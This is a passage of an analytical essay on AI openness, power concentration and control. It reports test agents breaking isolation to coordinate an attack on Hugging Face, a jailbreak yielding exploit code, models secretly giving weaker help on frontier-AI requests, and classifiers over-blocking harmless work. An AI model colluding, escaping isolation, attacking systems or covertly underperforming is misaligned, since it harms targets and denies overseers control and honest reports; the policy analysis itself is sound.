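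If a model did help someone make a dangerous virus, defence would be slow. Amodei's example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna's scientists settled on a vaccine design within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020. The first vaccines still did not gain approval until December, and by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. AI could shorten the design stage, but that stage took only days. Almost all the time went on testing vaccines on people, building factories and delivering billions of doses.

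Health agencies and vaccine developers aim to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, but even that might be too slow. If cases doubled every five days and nothing slowed them, one case would become about a million in 100 days. People would change their behaviour long before then, and masks, clean indoor air and isolation could slow the spread. But these measures don't depend on millions of people having a model that can design viruses.

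Pilz and colleagues also doubt that better AI would be enough to protect defenders in biology. Even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker model. This undermines Zuckerberg's reply that defenders will have more computing power and sometimes better models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI might increase it.

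Cybersecurity and biology also differ in how many defenders need access. Almost every organisation has software to protect, so millions of defenders could use a model that finds flaws. Far fewer people develop vaccines or track outbreaks, and most of them work for laboratories, companies or health agencies that a provider could identify. Giving everyone a model with dangerous biological skills would add many potential attackers for each useful defender. Some researchers in poorer countries or outside institutions would lose out if access were limited, but that is a reason to give them accounts, which a provider can do without publishing the weights.

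In biology, then, Amodei has the better argument about whether a very capable model would help attackers or defenders more. The evidence that existing models are that capable is much weaker, and the only randomised trial of this length and size found no clear effect on its main measure. This supports withholding the weights of models that rigorous tests show to have dangerous biological skills, but not those of the many open models that summarise letters, write software or help with ordinary research.

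### Resilience instead of restriction

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should prepare for misuse of AI and put much less effort into stopping its spread. The essay treats AI as a powerful but ordinary technology that people can keep under control. Their approach, which they call resilience, includes protecting democratic institutions, improving technical and official capacity to respond, and taking measures that would be useful however AI develops, according to a summary of the essay by Austin ML Journal Club, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The summary adds that Narayanan and Kapoor think preventing the spread of AI is infeasible and would probably make matters worse.

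The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues that stopping AI from spreading is "brittle" because it depends on a single chokepoint. If one developer publishes a dangerous model, or someone steals it, the whole policy fails. The alternative, resilience, spreads defences across society, so an attacker who gets past one still has to deal with others. For example, a criminal with a capable model might find that a hospital has already fixed its security flaws and backed up its records, and that its staff can work without computers for a day.

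Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, summarises their objections to extraordinary government action: it restricts people because of harms that officials expect but nobody has demonstrated, limits the freedom of people who have done nothing wrong, and bypasses normal policymaking. The first objection is strong for most cyberattacks, because governments can learn from early, limited cases. It is much weaker for a pandemic, where the first demonstration of harm could kill millions. Zuckerberg's plan to adjust if harmful examples of biological misuse appear has the same weakness.

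Resilience is difficult in practice mainly because so many people have to act. A rule about releasing models binds a handful of developers, whereas protecting the country's software involves every hospital, water company and town council. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments have been reluctant to pay for this, and that officials find it easier to justify restrictions on AI companies than society-wide measures. They warn that governments that don't invest in resilience now may later feel forced to adopt harsher and less effective restrictions.

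This makes resilience a better argument for spending money than for releasing every model immediately, because defences that a government has promised don't protect anyone until they are built. Restriction and resilience can also work together, since even a brittle restriction gives defenders time. The lag in cyber abilities already gives them time without any law.

In cybersecurity, defenders can make useful progress in a few months. Governments could pay for AI checks of the free software that everyone depends on, and for technicians to install the fixes in small hospitals. In biology, equivalent measures include checking orders for synthetic DNA, improving ventilation in public buildings and keeping vaccine factories ready. Zuckerberg supports two measures of this kind, tighter control of dangerous physical materials and faster approval of treatments. Most of these biological measures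 would take years, and a developer that published a dangerous model in the meantime could not take it back.

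## Would many powerful AI systems keep one another in check?

An AI system could do great harm because a criminal directs it or because it pursues aims that nobody gave it. Some supporters of wide distribution argue that if many people have powerful AI systems, the other systems will stop the harmful one in both cases.

### The exchange of 2015

The idea that many powerful AI systems would keep one another in check was one of the ideas behind OpenAI. When it began as a nonprofit in December 2015, OpenAI said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", and promised to share any patents and encourage its researchers to publish their work (OpenAI, 2015). Its co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, did not think anyone could prevent powerful AI. Altman had told Musk in an email in May 2015 that stopping its development was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good if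 someone other than Google developed it first (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*).

The journalist Steven Levy asked whether free AI would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to do the same. He was more afraid of a single, far stronger AI, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or a malicious person gained control of it.

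Six days after OpenAI's announcement, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought Levy's question took too much for granted, because Dr. Evil might not be able to control such a system at all. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for years before switching it on, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother. Dr. Amoral is faster, so Dr. Good's best hope is that the most talented researchers join the careful side. But if Dr. Good publishes each discovery, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the tests, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace of development.

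Alexander's argument depends on two conditions. One is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from modest to superhuman ability too quickly for others to build rivals. The other is that such an AI is hard to control. He granted that OpenAI's approach makes good sense if progress is slow and control is easy.

OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, accepted much of this in private. In an early email quoted by Willison (2024), he wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous. He expected OpenAI to become less open as it neared its goal and thought it could share AI's benefits without sharing the science.

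In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) judged openness about safety measures and goals plausibly good. But in a passage quoted in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), he warned that openness about source code, science and perhaps capability could make competition so tight that the winner would have no room for safety measures. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would need very large computing resources.

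Hibbard was right about the computing power, so a careless individual who downloads an AI system can't get far ahead of everyone else, though a careless company with a data centre still could. Progress since 2015 has also been closer to Alexander's slow case, with several companies usually within months of one another. But his fast case remains possible if AI takes over AI research.

### Zuckerberg's lawyers

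In his August 2026 essay for Meta, Mark Zuckerberg makes a "balance of power" the foundation of AI safety. He wants as many people and businesses as possible to have agents that pursue their own goals and check one another. He would also like several leading laboratories to build models with different values.

His example of the superintelligent lawyer shows what is right about this. If everyone had one, a tenant who now loses because she can't afford legal advice could answer her landlord properly. Even a lawyer much weaker than the landlord's would be much better than none.

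The better case could still lose, because the landlord could buy a thousand times as much computing power as the tenant at Meta's auction. This might make no difference in a dispute over a deposit, because both lawyers would quickly find the few rules that matter. But in a patent case with millions of documents, the side that can search more of them may find the decisive one. Universal access therefore helps most in small cases, while the richer side keeps much of its advantage in large ones.

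The lawyers in the example also argue before a court, which decides the case and can enforce its decision against either side. Zuckerberg compares his balance of power to democratic institutions, which also need courts and officials who obey them. If two companies' superintelligent systems came into conflict, there might be nobody strong enough to make the loser accept a ruling.

### What mutual checking requires

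AI systems can restrain one another without a judge only if they are similarly strong, have different interests, don't fail at the same time, and have enough time to respond.

The leading companies are close to comparable in strength, since their best models scored within a few points of one another in September 2026. But a person with one free AI agent is far weaker than a company running 100,000 copies of the same model. Many weak agents could combine against a strong one, as citizens do, but they would first have to notice the danger and agree on what to do.

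Powers of similar strength don't always restrain one another. Between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves, partly to keep any one of them from gaining too much on the others. This preserved the balance among the three, but Poland ceased to exist as a state. AI companies, or their systems, might likewise find it easier to share an advantage over the public than to fight over it.

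The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 offers limited evidence about whether AI systems' interests would lead them to check one another. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and some 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises the findings of investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI. The full report (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active around the peak took part, that one declined, and that outside intervention, not resistance by other agents, ended the attack.

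Each agent had its own task to pass, but Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they often helped their "peers" when doing so did nothing for their own task. Some even ended their own runs early to get information for the others.

Most of the agents were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model. GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. The agents were all trying to pass the same kind of test, so they had little reason to oppose one another. Models from rival companies, working for people with opposed interests, might behave differently. But the incident is a good reason not to count copies as independent checks. If a billion people had personal agents based on one Meta model, the agents might still act together in a situation that Meta had not foreseen.

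Having many checks can also be of little use if they fail together. Suppose five systems watch for a certain kind of attack, and each misses it 10 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all five miss it once in 100,000 attacks (0.1⁵). But if half of each system's failures come from a flaw that all five share, they all miss it about 5 per cent of the time, which is 5,000 times as often.

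AI models may share flaws for many reasons, including similar training data and being built from the same open-weight models. Distillation may be another, because a model that learns from a rival's answers can also learn its mistakes. Zuckerberg defends distillation on the principle that anyone may learn from what they can observe. It can help weaker developers catch up, but it may also make their models fail in more similar ways.

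The time available to respond depends on the kind of attack. Hugging Face could shut the agents out after several days, whereas a new virus might already have spread widely before anyone identified it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. People could let defensive AI systems respond without human approval, which would save time but give people less control over the systems that protect them.

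### An AI that improves itself

Zuckerberg raises the hardest problem for his own theory. Once AI systems can improve themselves, a laboratory that doesn't devote a lot of computing power to self-improvement will fall behind. He suggests that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, out of each gigawatt. It could then outmatch everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's computing power.

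The fraction could be very small. If a laboratory has a share s of the world's computing power and uses it k times as efficiently as everyone else, it outmatches all of them together when:

s × k > 1 − s, or s > 1 / (k + 1)

If k is 100, a laboratory needs slightly less than 1 per cent of the world's computing power to break the balance of power, even if everyone else on Earth has an agent.

Current improvements are far smaller than a hundredfold gain. Willison reports that OpenAI used its Sol model to cut the cost of serving its models by 20 per cent. That gives 1.25 times as much output for the same money, and a hundredfold gain would take about 21 such cuts in a row. Nobody knows whether a self-improving system could find that many.

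Zuckerberg thinks several laboratories must keep up to preserve a balance, and that the simplest way is for them to develop self-improving AI at around the same time. He also wants Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies to build enough computing power to stay competitive while using "the significant majority" of it for people's own goals.

Whether laboratories can keep pace with one another depends on how fast their systems improve. A laboratory eight weeks behind has about 81 per cent of the leader's efficiency if efficiency doubles every six months, but less than 0.5 per cent if it doubles every week. Zuckerberg says that even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable, before self-improvement has begun in earnest.

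His promise about the majority of computing power faces the dilemma he started with. A laboratory that spends 80 per cent of its computing power on users could lose to one that spends 80 per cent on self-improvement. The promise would hold only if all the leading laboratories made it and could check that the others kept it. Even then, the balance would mainly be between a few laboratories, because everyone else's agents would run on those laboratories' machines or on weaker models.

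Zuckerberg also expects wide use to solve the control problem. He argues that people won't trust agents that act against their interests, so by the time billions of people use and scrutinise agents, developers will have aligned them with their users. Popularity would be decent evidence that agents handle ordinary tasks well, but much weaker evidence about how they behave in rare situations or whether they have faults that users can't see.

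Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quote a blunter objection from Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development. Models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and he asked why Meta thought anyone could control something much smarter. Chan and Ortutay add that Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The theory that safety requires several laboratories to keep up therefore also supports the case for Meta's own spending.

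### How more teams can mean less care

Rivals may keep one another in check, but competition also makes them hurry. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an early critique of OpenAI, argues that however dangerous Google's DeepMind might have been without a race, a credible competitor made it more dangerous.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

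A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In their simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All choose the same s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the cut gains it ε × se/μ. But the team might have won anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely for nothing, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

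se / μ = 1 / n, which gives s = μ / (en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least as large as en. More teams or more enmity raise the risk, while a larger μ lowers it because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The table uses their formulas with μ set to 1, which means a team can make up for the largest possible capability gap by dropping all its precautions.

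| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is higher with five teams. It is lowest when teams know nothing, because a team that knows it is weak, or knows a rival is close behind, has more reason to take chances. Real AI companies can see one another's test scores, so their race is closer to the bottom row.

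More teams can occasionally make the race safer. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, for example, the risk falls from about 2 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that the race has a single winner, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that nobody outside the race can punish carelessness. In reality, customers avoid unreliable products, courts award damages and regulators can demand tests. The model also leaves out ordinary mistakes, since it assumes that a team with no rivals always chooses complete safety and never has a disaster.

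The model's biggest assumption is that the first powerful AI determines the whole outcome, which leaves no room for the balance of power that Zuckerberg wants. If several AIs can coexist and restrain one another, the model may not apply. But Zuckerberg's account of self-improvement describes a race in which one system could overtake all the rest. If he is right about that danger, the risk described in the model applies to the laboratories he wants to see keep pace.

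*Racing to the Precipice* recommends reducing enmity between teams and, in most cases, the number of teams. Merging teams would do both, but would also concentrate power. The paper lists sharing technologies and discoveries as a way to reduce enmity, so some forms of openness could make a race safer.

### Competition that nobody wins

People could lose control even if no laboratory pulls ahead and every AI obeys its owner. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary competition could cause this.

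Suppose ten freight companies use AI to set prices and choose routes. In nine of them, a manager approves each decision, which takes an hour. The tenth lets its system act immediately and wins contracts from the others. The nine then have to drop the manager's approval or lose more business. People now make fewer of the decisions, even though nobody has seized power and no AI has disobeyed.

Kulveit and colleagues think the same pressure will affect governments and culture as well as business. Like Drago and Laine, they argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work. In the United States, consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. If AI does the work instead, people will have less to spend, and businesses will have less reason to serve them.

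In the milder outcome they describe, people stay comfortable or grow richer, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable. Political action might prevent this, but companies that profit from replacing people could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

This argument is harder for supporters of wide distribution to answer than the fear of a rogue superintelligence. Giving every freight company an equally good AI doesn't remove the pressure to drop human approval, and may increase it, because every company then has a rival that could drop it first. Aligning each system with its owner doesn't help either, because the owners choose to give up control.

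Zuckerberg expects people to still have work because he thinks computing power will always be limited, so it will make sense to use AI for new inventions before using it to do existing jobs. Limited computing power may preserve jobs, but it doesn't guarantee good wages. If an AI system can do a job for $2 an hour, few employers will pay a person much more. Wages would stay higher if computing power stayed expensive.

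Nobody has yet observed the whole process. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of American income has stayed stable for over a century, despite many waves of automation, but argue that earlier machines replaced particular tasks, whereas AI may replace nearly all thinking work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. A financial crash, a war or a public revolt could interrupt that progress.

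A government could also require human approval in all ten freight companies, which would remove the tenth company's advantage. Countries have made similar rules for working hours and safety equipment. But foreign competitors might ignore such rules. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Agreeing to slow down

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among America's leading AI developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that competition made it hard for any of them to slow down alone.

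In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Suppose each company rates the outcome 4 if it races while its rival slows down, 3 if both slow down, 2 if both race, and 1 if it slows down alone. Racing gains a company one point whether its rival races or slows down, so both race and get 2 instead of the 3 they would get if both slowed down.

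The problem is easier to solve if companies fear the technology. If racing alone seems so dangerous that they rate it only 2, each company would rather slow down, provided it can be sure that its rival will too. They then lack a way to check whether the other is slowing down.

Employees of the leading companies asked for roughly this in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do so now (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The letter doesn't call for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Willison counted 1,324 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Sutskever,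 who now runs his own company.

Companies did less in response to earlier appeals, although those appeals asked for more. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* lists Musk among the signatories. That July he announced his AI company, xAI. He may have concluded that others would race anyway, which is the reasoning that creates the dilemma.

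According to the news agency ANI, Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Evaluators can see what a company is doing, so they could give rivals some of the assurance they need, but they don't slow anyone down by themselves. A common limit on the pace of progress could preserve the lead of companies already ahead, including Anthropic.

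Zuckerberg's August essay opposes slowing American releases "even by a month", because foreign laboratories might overtake American ones. He accepts that laboratories should "coordinate and adjust" if a self-improving AI shows signs of harmful behaviour, but they would then need tools that *Pacing the Frontier* says don't exist.

An agreement to slow AI development is harder to reach when there are many developers. With three laboratories, three pairs have to trust each other, but with twenty, 190 pairs do. People who download a model complicate an agreement less, because they usually lack the computing power to build its successor. Spreading the ability to train frontier models would therefore weaken a slowdown more than spreading the use of existing ones.

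### When a single controller is wrong

Reducing the field to one developer would end the race, but nobody could then correct that developer's mistakes. In 2015, Altman feared that a single AI could go "off the rails" with nothing to counteract it. Alexander's reply doesn't remove that concern, because Dr. Good may be careful and still be wrong.

Rivals are particularly good at correcting mistakes that cause harm slowly. In the 1480s the king of Portugal turned down Columbus's plan to sail west, but Columbus could take it to Spain. When the Chinese court ended its great ocean voyages in the 1430s, the admirals had no other Chinese ruler to ask. If one AI developer's model gives bad medical advice or ignores a promising line of research, another developer can do better, and users can compare the two.

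If a disaster can't be reversed, whether many developers are safer than one depends on how often the others can contain one developer's failure. Suppose each developer has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of a dangerous AI. With five developers, the chance that at least one loses control is about 23 per cent, if their failures are independent. If the others contain nine out of ten such failures, the risk of an uncontained one falls to about 2.5 per cent, half the risk with a single developer. If they contain only half, the risk is about 12 per cent. Five developers are as safe as one when the others contain about 80 per cent of failures.

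That calculation favours having many developers by assuming that the race doesn't make anyone more careless. It also assumes that a lone developer is as careful as each of the five, although a company or government with no rivals may become complacent or hide its errors. The case for several developers is strongest if AI improves gradually and failures take days or weeks to spread. If one system could outgrow the others within a week, they would contain very few of its failures, however many people owned AI systems.

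## Can dangerous capabilities be restricted without handing power to a few?

If some AI capabilities are too dangerous to give to everyone, somebody has to decide who gets them. Critics of restriction think whoever decides will gain too much power and may use safety as an excuse to keep it. Events in 2026 partly tested their predictions.

### Howard's argument in steps

In July 2023 Jeremy Howard replied to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and ways to enforce them. Howard pointed out that many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. His argument has five steps:

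1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen. People can use it for almost anything, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm.
2. If the law demands such a guarantee, developers have to keep the full model to themselves and offer everyone else a narrow, filtered service.
3. People with the full model can study it, alter it and use it to build better ones, so their advantage over people with only the service grows.
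4. Nobody who wants money or power can afford to go without the full model. They will steal the weights, train a model of their own, or work their way into the companies and government offices that control access.
5. The strongest AI therefore ends up with the rich and the unscrupulous, and the public has nothing to match it.

Howard wanted governments to regulate what people do with AI rather than who may build it. People who misused a model would be liable for the harm, companies would disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure, and laboratories would secure equipment such as DNA printers.

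The second step is the weakest, because regulators don't require makers of cars or medicines to guarantee that their products are harmless. If they asked only whether a model adds a serious danger that society can't contain, most models would pass and developers could still publish the weights. Howard's worry would remain for the few that failed, because a small number of people would have the full version while everyone else had less.

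### Licences and regulatory capture

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to the proposal that only licensed organisations should build the most capable models. They argued that criminals would ignore the rule and that building a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, for example, the computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed level of accuracy fell 44-fold.

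Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models at the time, cost less than $1 million to train. Its developers used 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. That comes to roughly $800,000 at the lowest rental price Narayanan and Kapoor found, and $2.3 million at the highest.

They concluded that licensing would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few years at most. If costs fell as fast as they did for image classifiers, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in eight or nine years. Language model costs may be falling faster. But even a delay of two or three years could be valuable if governments used it to develop vaccines and repair software.

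Narayanan and Kapoor also feared that licensing would leave thousands of products running on the same few models, so that one security flaw would expose them all. The products would also share the models' mistakes. If every employer used the same hiring tool, an applicant it wrongly rejected would be turned down everywhere she applied.

Their last objection was regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Licensed companies would have more influence over policy and could dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders. Howard thought a licensing board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world", because it would decide who could build the most powerful technology.

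This fear is reasonable, since the Stationers' Company helped to censor England's printers and also kept out its own competitors. But companies can also capture a government by persuading it not to regulate them. Chipmakers and cloud companies profit from few restrictions on models, just as developers of closed models may profit from many.

### Can governments limit training?

Howard claimed that nobody could enforce limits on the computing power used for training, because people could link their home computers over the internet and train a model together. Volunteers had already pooled their machines for scientific projects such as Folding@home. He argued that governments would have to monitor personal computers everywhere to prevent such training.

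So far this prediction has not held up. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. Even that run used specialised AI chips, spread across different locations. Linking ordinary devices is much less efficient, and the post cites an estimate that training a frontier model this way would need 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's phones and computers.

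Alexander defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI chips together. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. He compares this to the American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which apply to factories and pharmacies and don't require searching ordinary homes. He concedes that governments might have to tax or redesign consumer chips if production roughly doubled, which he expects in the mid-2030s at current growth rates.

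This answers Howard's point about surveillance better than his point about power. Under Plan A, the chips would eventually carry software that let either the US or Chinese government stop them at any time. Laptop owners would not be affected, but every company and country that relied on a large data centre would depend on both governments not to stop its chips.

Plan A would also ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030. To keep power dispersed, it would require developers to publish their research methods and would give smaller countries a share of computing power. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban without the sharing measures.

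Providers of closed services already monitor their users. After a gunman killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned his account months earlier. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to tell the authorities, and the company's leaders decided not to. Dissidents and murderers alike can avoid this kind of monitoring by running a downloaded model.

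Howard was more accurate in predicting that others would obtain comparable models. He expected some to use bribery, blackmail or theft, and some companies to spend about $100 million training their own. Training a new frontier model now costs billions, according to Konwinski in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, which means far fewer companies can afford it. But Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders through their own research and, American officials say, through distillation. A restriction that binds only American companies therefore doesn't keep a capability exclusive for long.

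### Who got Claude Mythos

In early April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview but did not sell it to the public. It started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected partners so that they could protect their software against AI attacks. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* lists Apple and Nvidia among them. On 2 June, the company announced an extension to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to a copy of its home page that Robelk posted in *Fable 5 is nothing besides expensive loops*.

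On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners and released Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the public. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

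Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, which makes it very attractive to criminals. In Fable 5, separate programs called classifiers check requests and answers and block those that could help an attacker. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless as well, because it preferred annoying some users to missing an attack. It also began to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards.

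This resembles Howard's second step, in which a few insiders have the full model and the public gets a filtered service. The choice of partners made some sense, since a fix from Apple protects every iPhone that installs it. But Anthropic made the choice itself, and a small company with equally important software had no right to join. Apple and Nvidia, already among the most powerful companies in the world, got better tools than their smaller competitors.

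Within three months, anyone with a subscription could use most of the new model's abilities, though not the strongest hacking ones, so the gap between insiders and the public was less permanent than Howard feared. Outsiders cannot easily tell what the partners did with the model beyond repairing their own software, so it is unclear how much the partners gained from the delay.

Another of Anthropic's restrictions is harder to defend. Willison (2026) describes an outcry over a policy in the documentation for Fable and Mythos. The models were to recognise requests about developing frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. Willison welcomed this but wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether. Limiting this help hinders rival developers and university researchers, so Anthropic benefits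 commercially whatever its reasons.

Konwinski, a co-founder of the data and AI company Databricks, thinks Anthropic's deeper mistake was assuming that the decision was its to make. He accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, and that many people at the leading companies are thoughtful. But he writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". He objects to a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do the most advanced work only by joining one of a few secretive companies.

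Konwinski's remedy is a shared research centre with public and charitable money, frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. It would let independent researchers check the companies' claims. But the companies would still have to supply their models, and someone would have to decide which researchers got in. Konwinski also concedes that the centre's budget would not match those of the largest companies.

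### The eighteen-day suspension

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export-control powers for such a purpose.

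Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order did not explain the danger. Officials had given it only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards. Anthropic later learned that the concern came from work by researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and hosts its models. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

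Anthropic then gave the same task to other models and reports that all of them could write the same exploit code, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order took a product away from millions of people while attackers still had access to the ability that had worried officials. But Anthropic was describing its own product and had a great deal of money at stake. The company also says government testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but the testers might have thought so and still wanted the fault repaired first.

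Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with officials to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

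Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Such refusals hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when it tried to investigate the July break-in.

The episode partly supports Howard, though he worried mainly that safety rules would entrench companies and said less about the government's power over them. In June the government overruled a company within hours, without a published standard or a hearing, and customers worldwide lost access. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian news report, quotes the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, as raising the issue of technological sovereignty. On Philip Pettit's definition, power of this kind dominates people even if officials use it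 rarely and with good motives.

The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove points out that Anthropic's planned share sale also gave it a strong incentive to make peace with the government. None of this proves that the order was a punishment. But a government that can shut down a company's main product without giving reasons can put pressure on that company without openly threatening it.

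Anthropic afterwards promised to give government agencies earlier access to its strongest models, assign staff to help test them, and supply computing power for government research. These measures may well catch dangerous faults. They also give the executive branch a period of exclusive access, and Anthropic made no similar promise to legislators or courts.

The company is also drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They propose to score each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale might have prevented the suspension, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools would get a low score. But if governments adopt it, some of the largest companies will have written the test that smaller rivals must pass. Anthropic has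 invited other developers to take part, which partly reduces this danger.

### What the law says about open weights

American law does little to control the release of model weights. In 2024 a federal agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and recommended that the government prepare to act if the evidence changed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) found that governments recognised withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards but had no clear procedure for requiring it. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage serious risks, but leaves most technical decisions to them.

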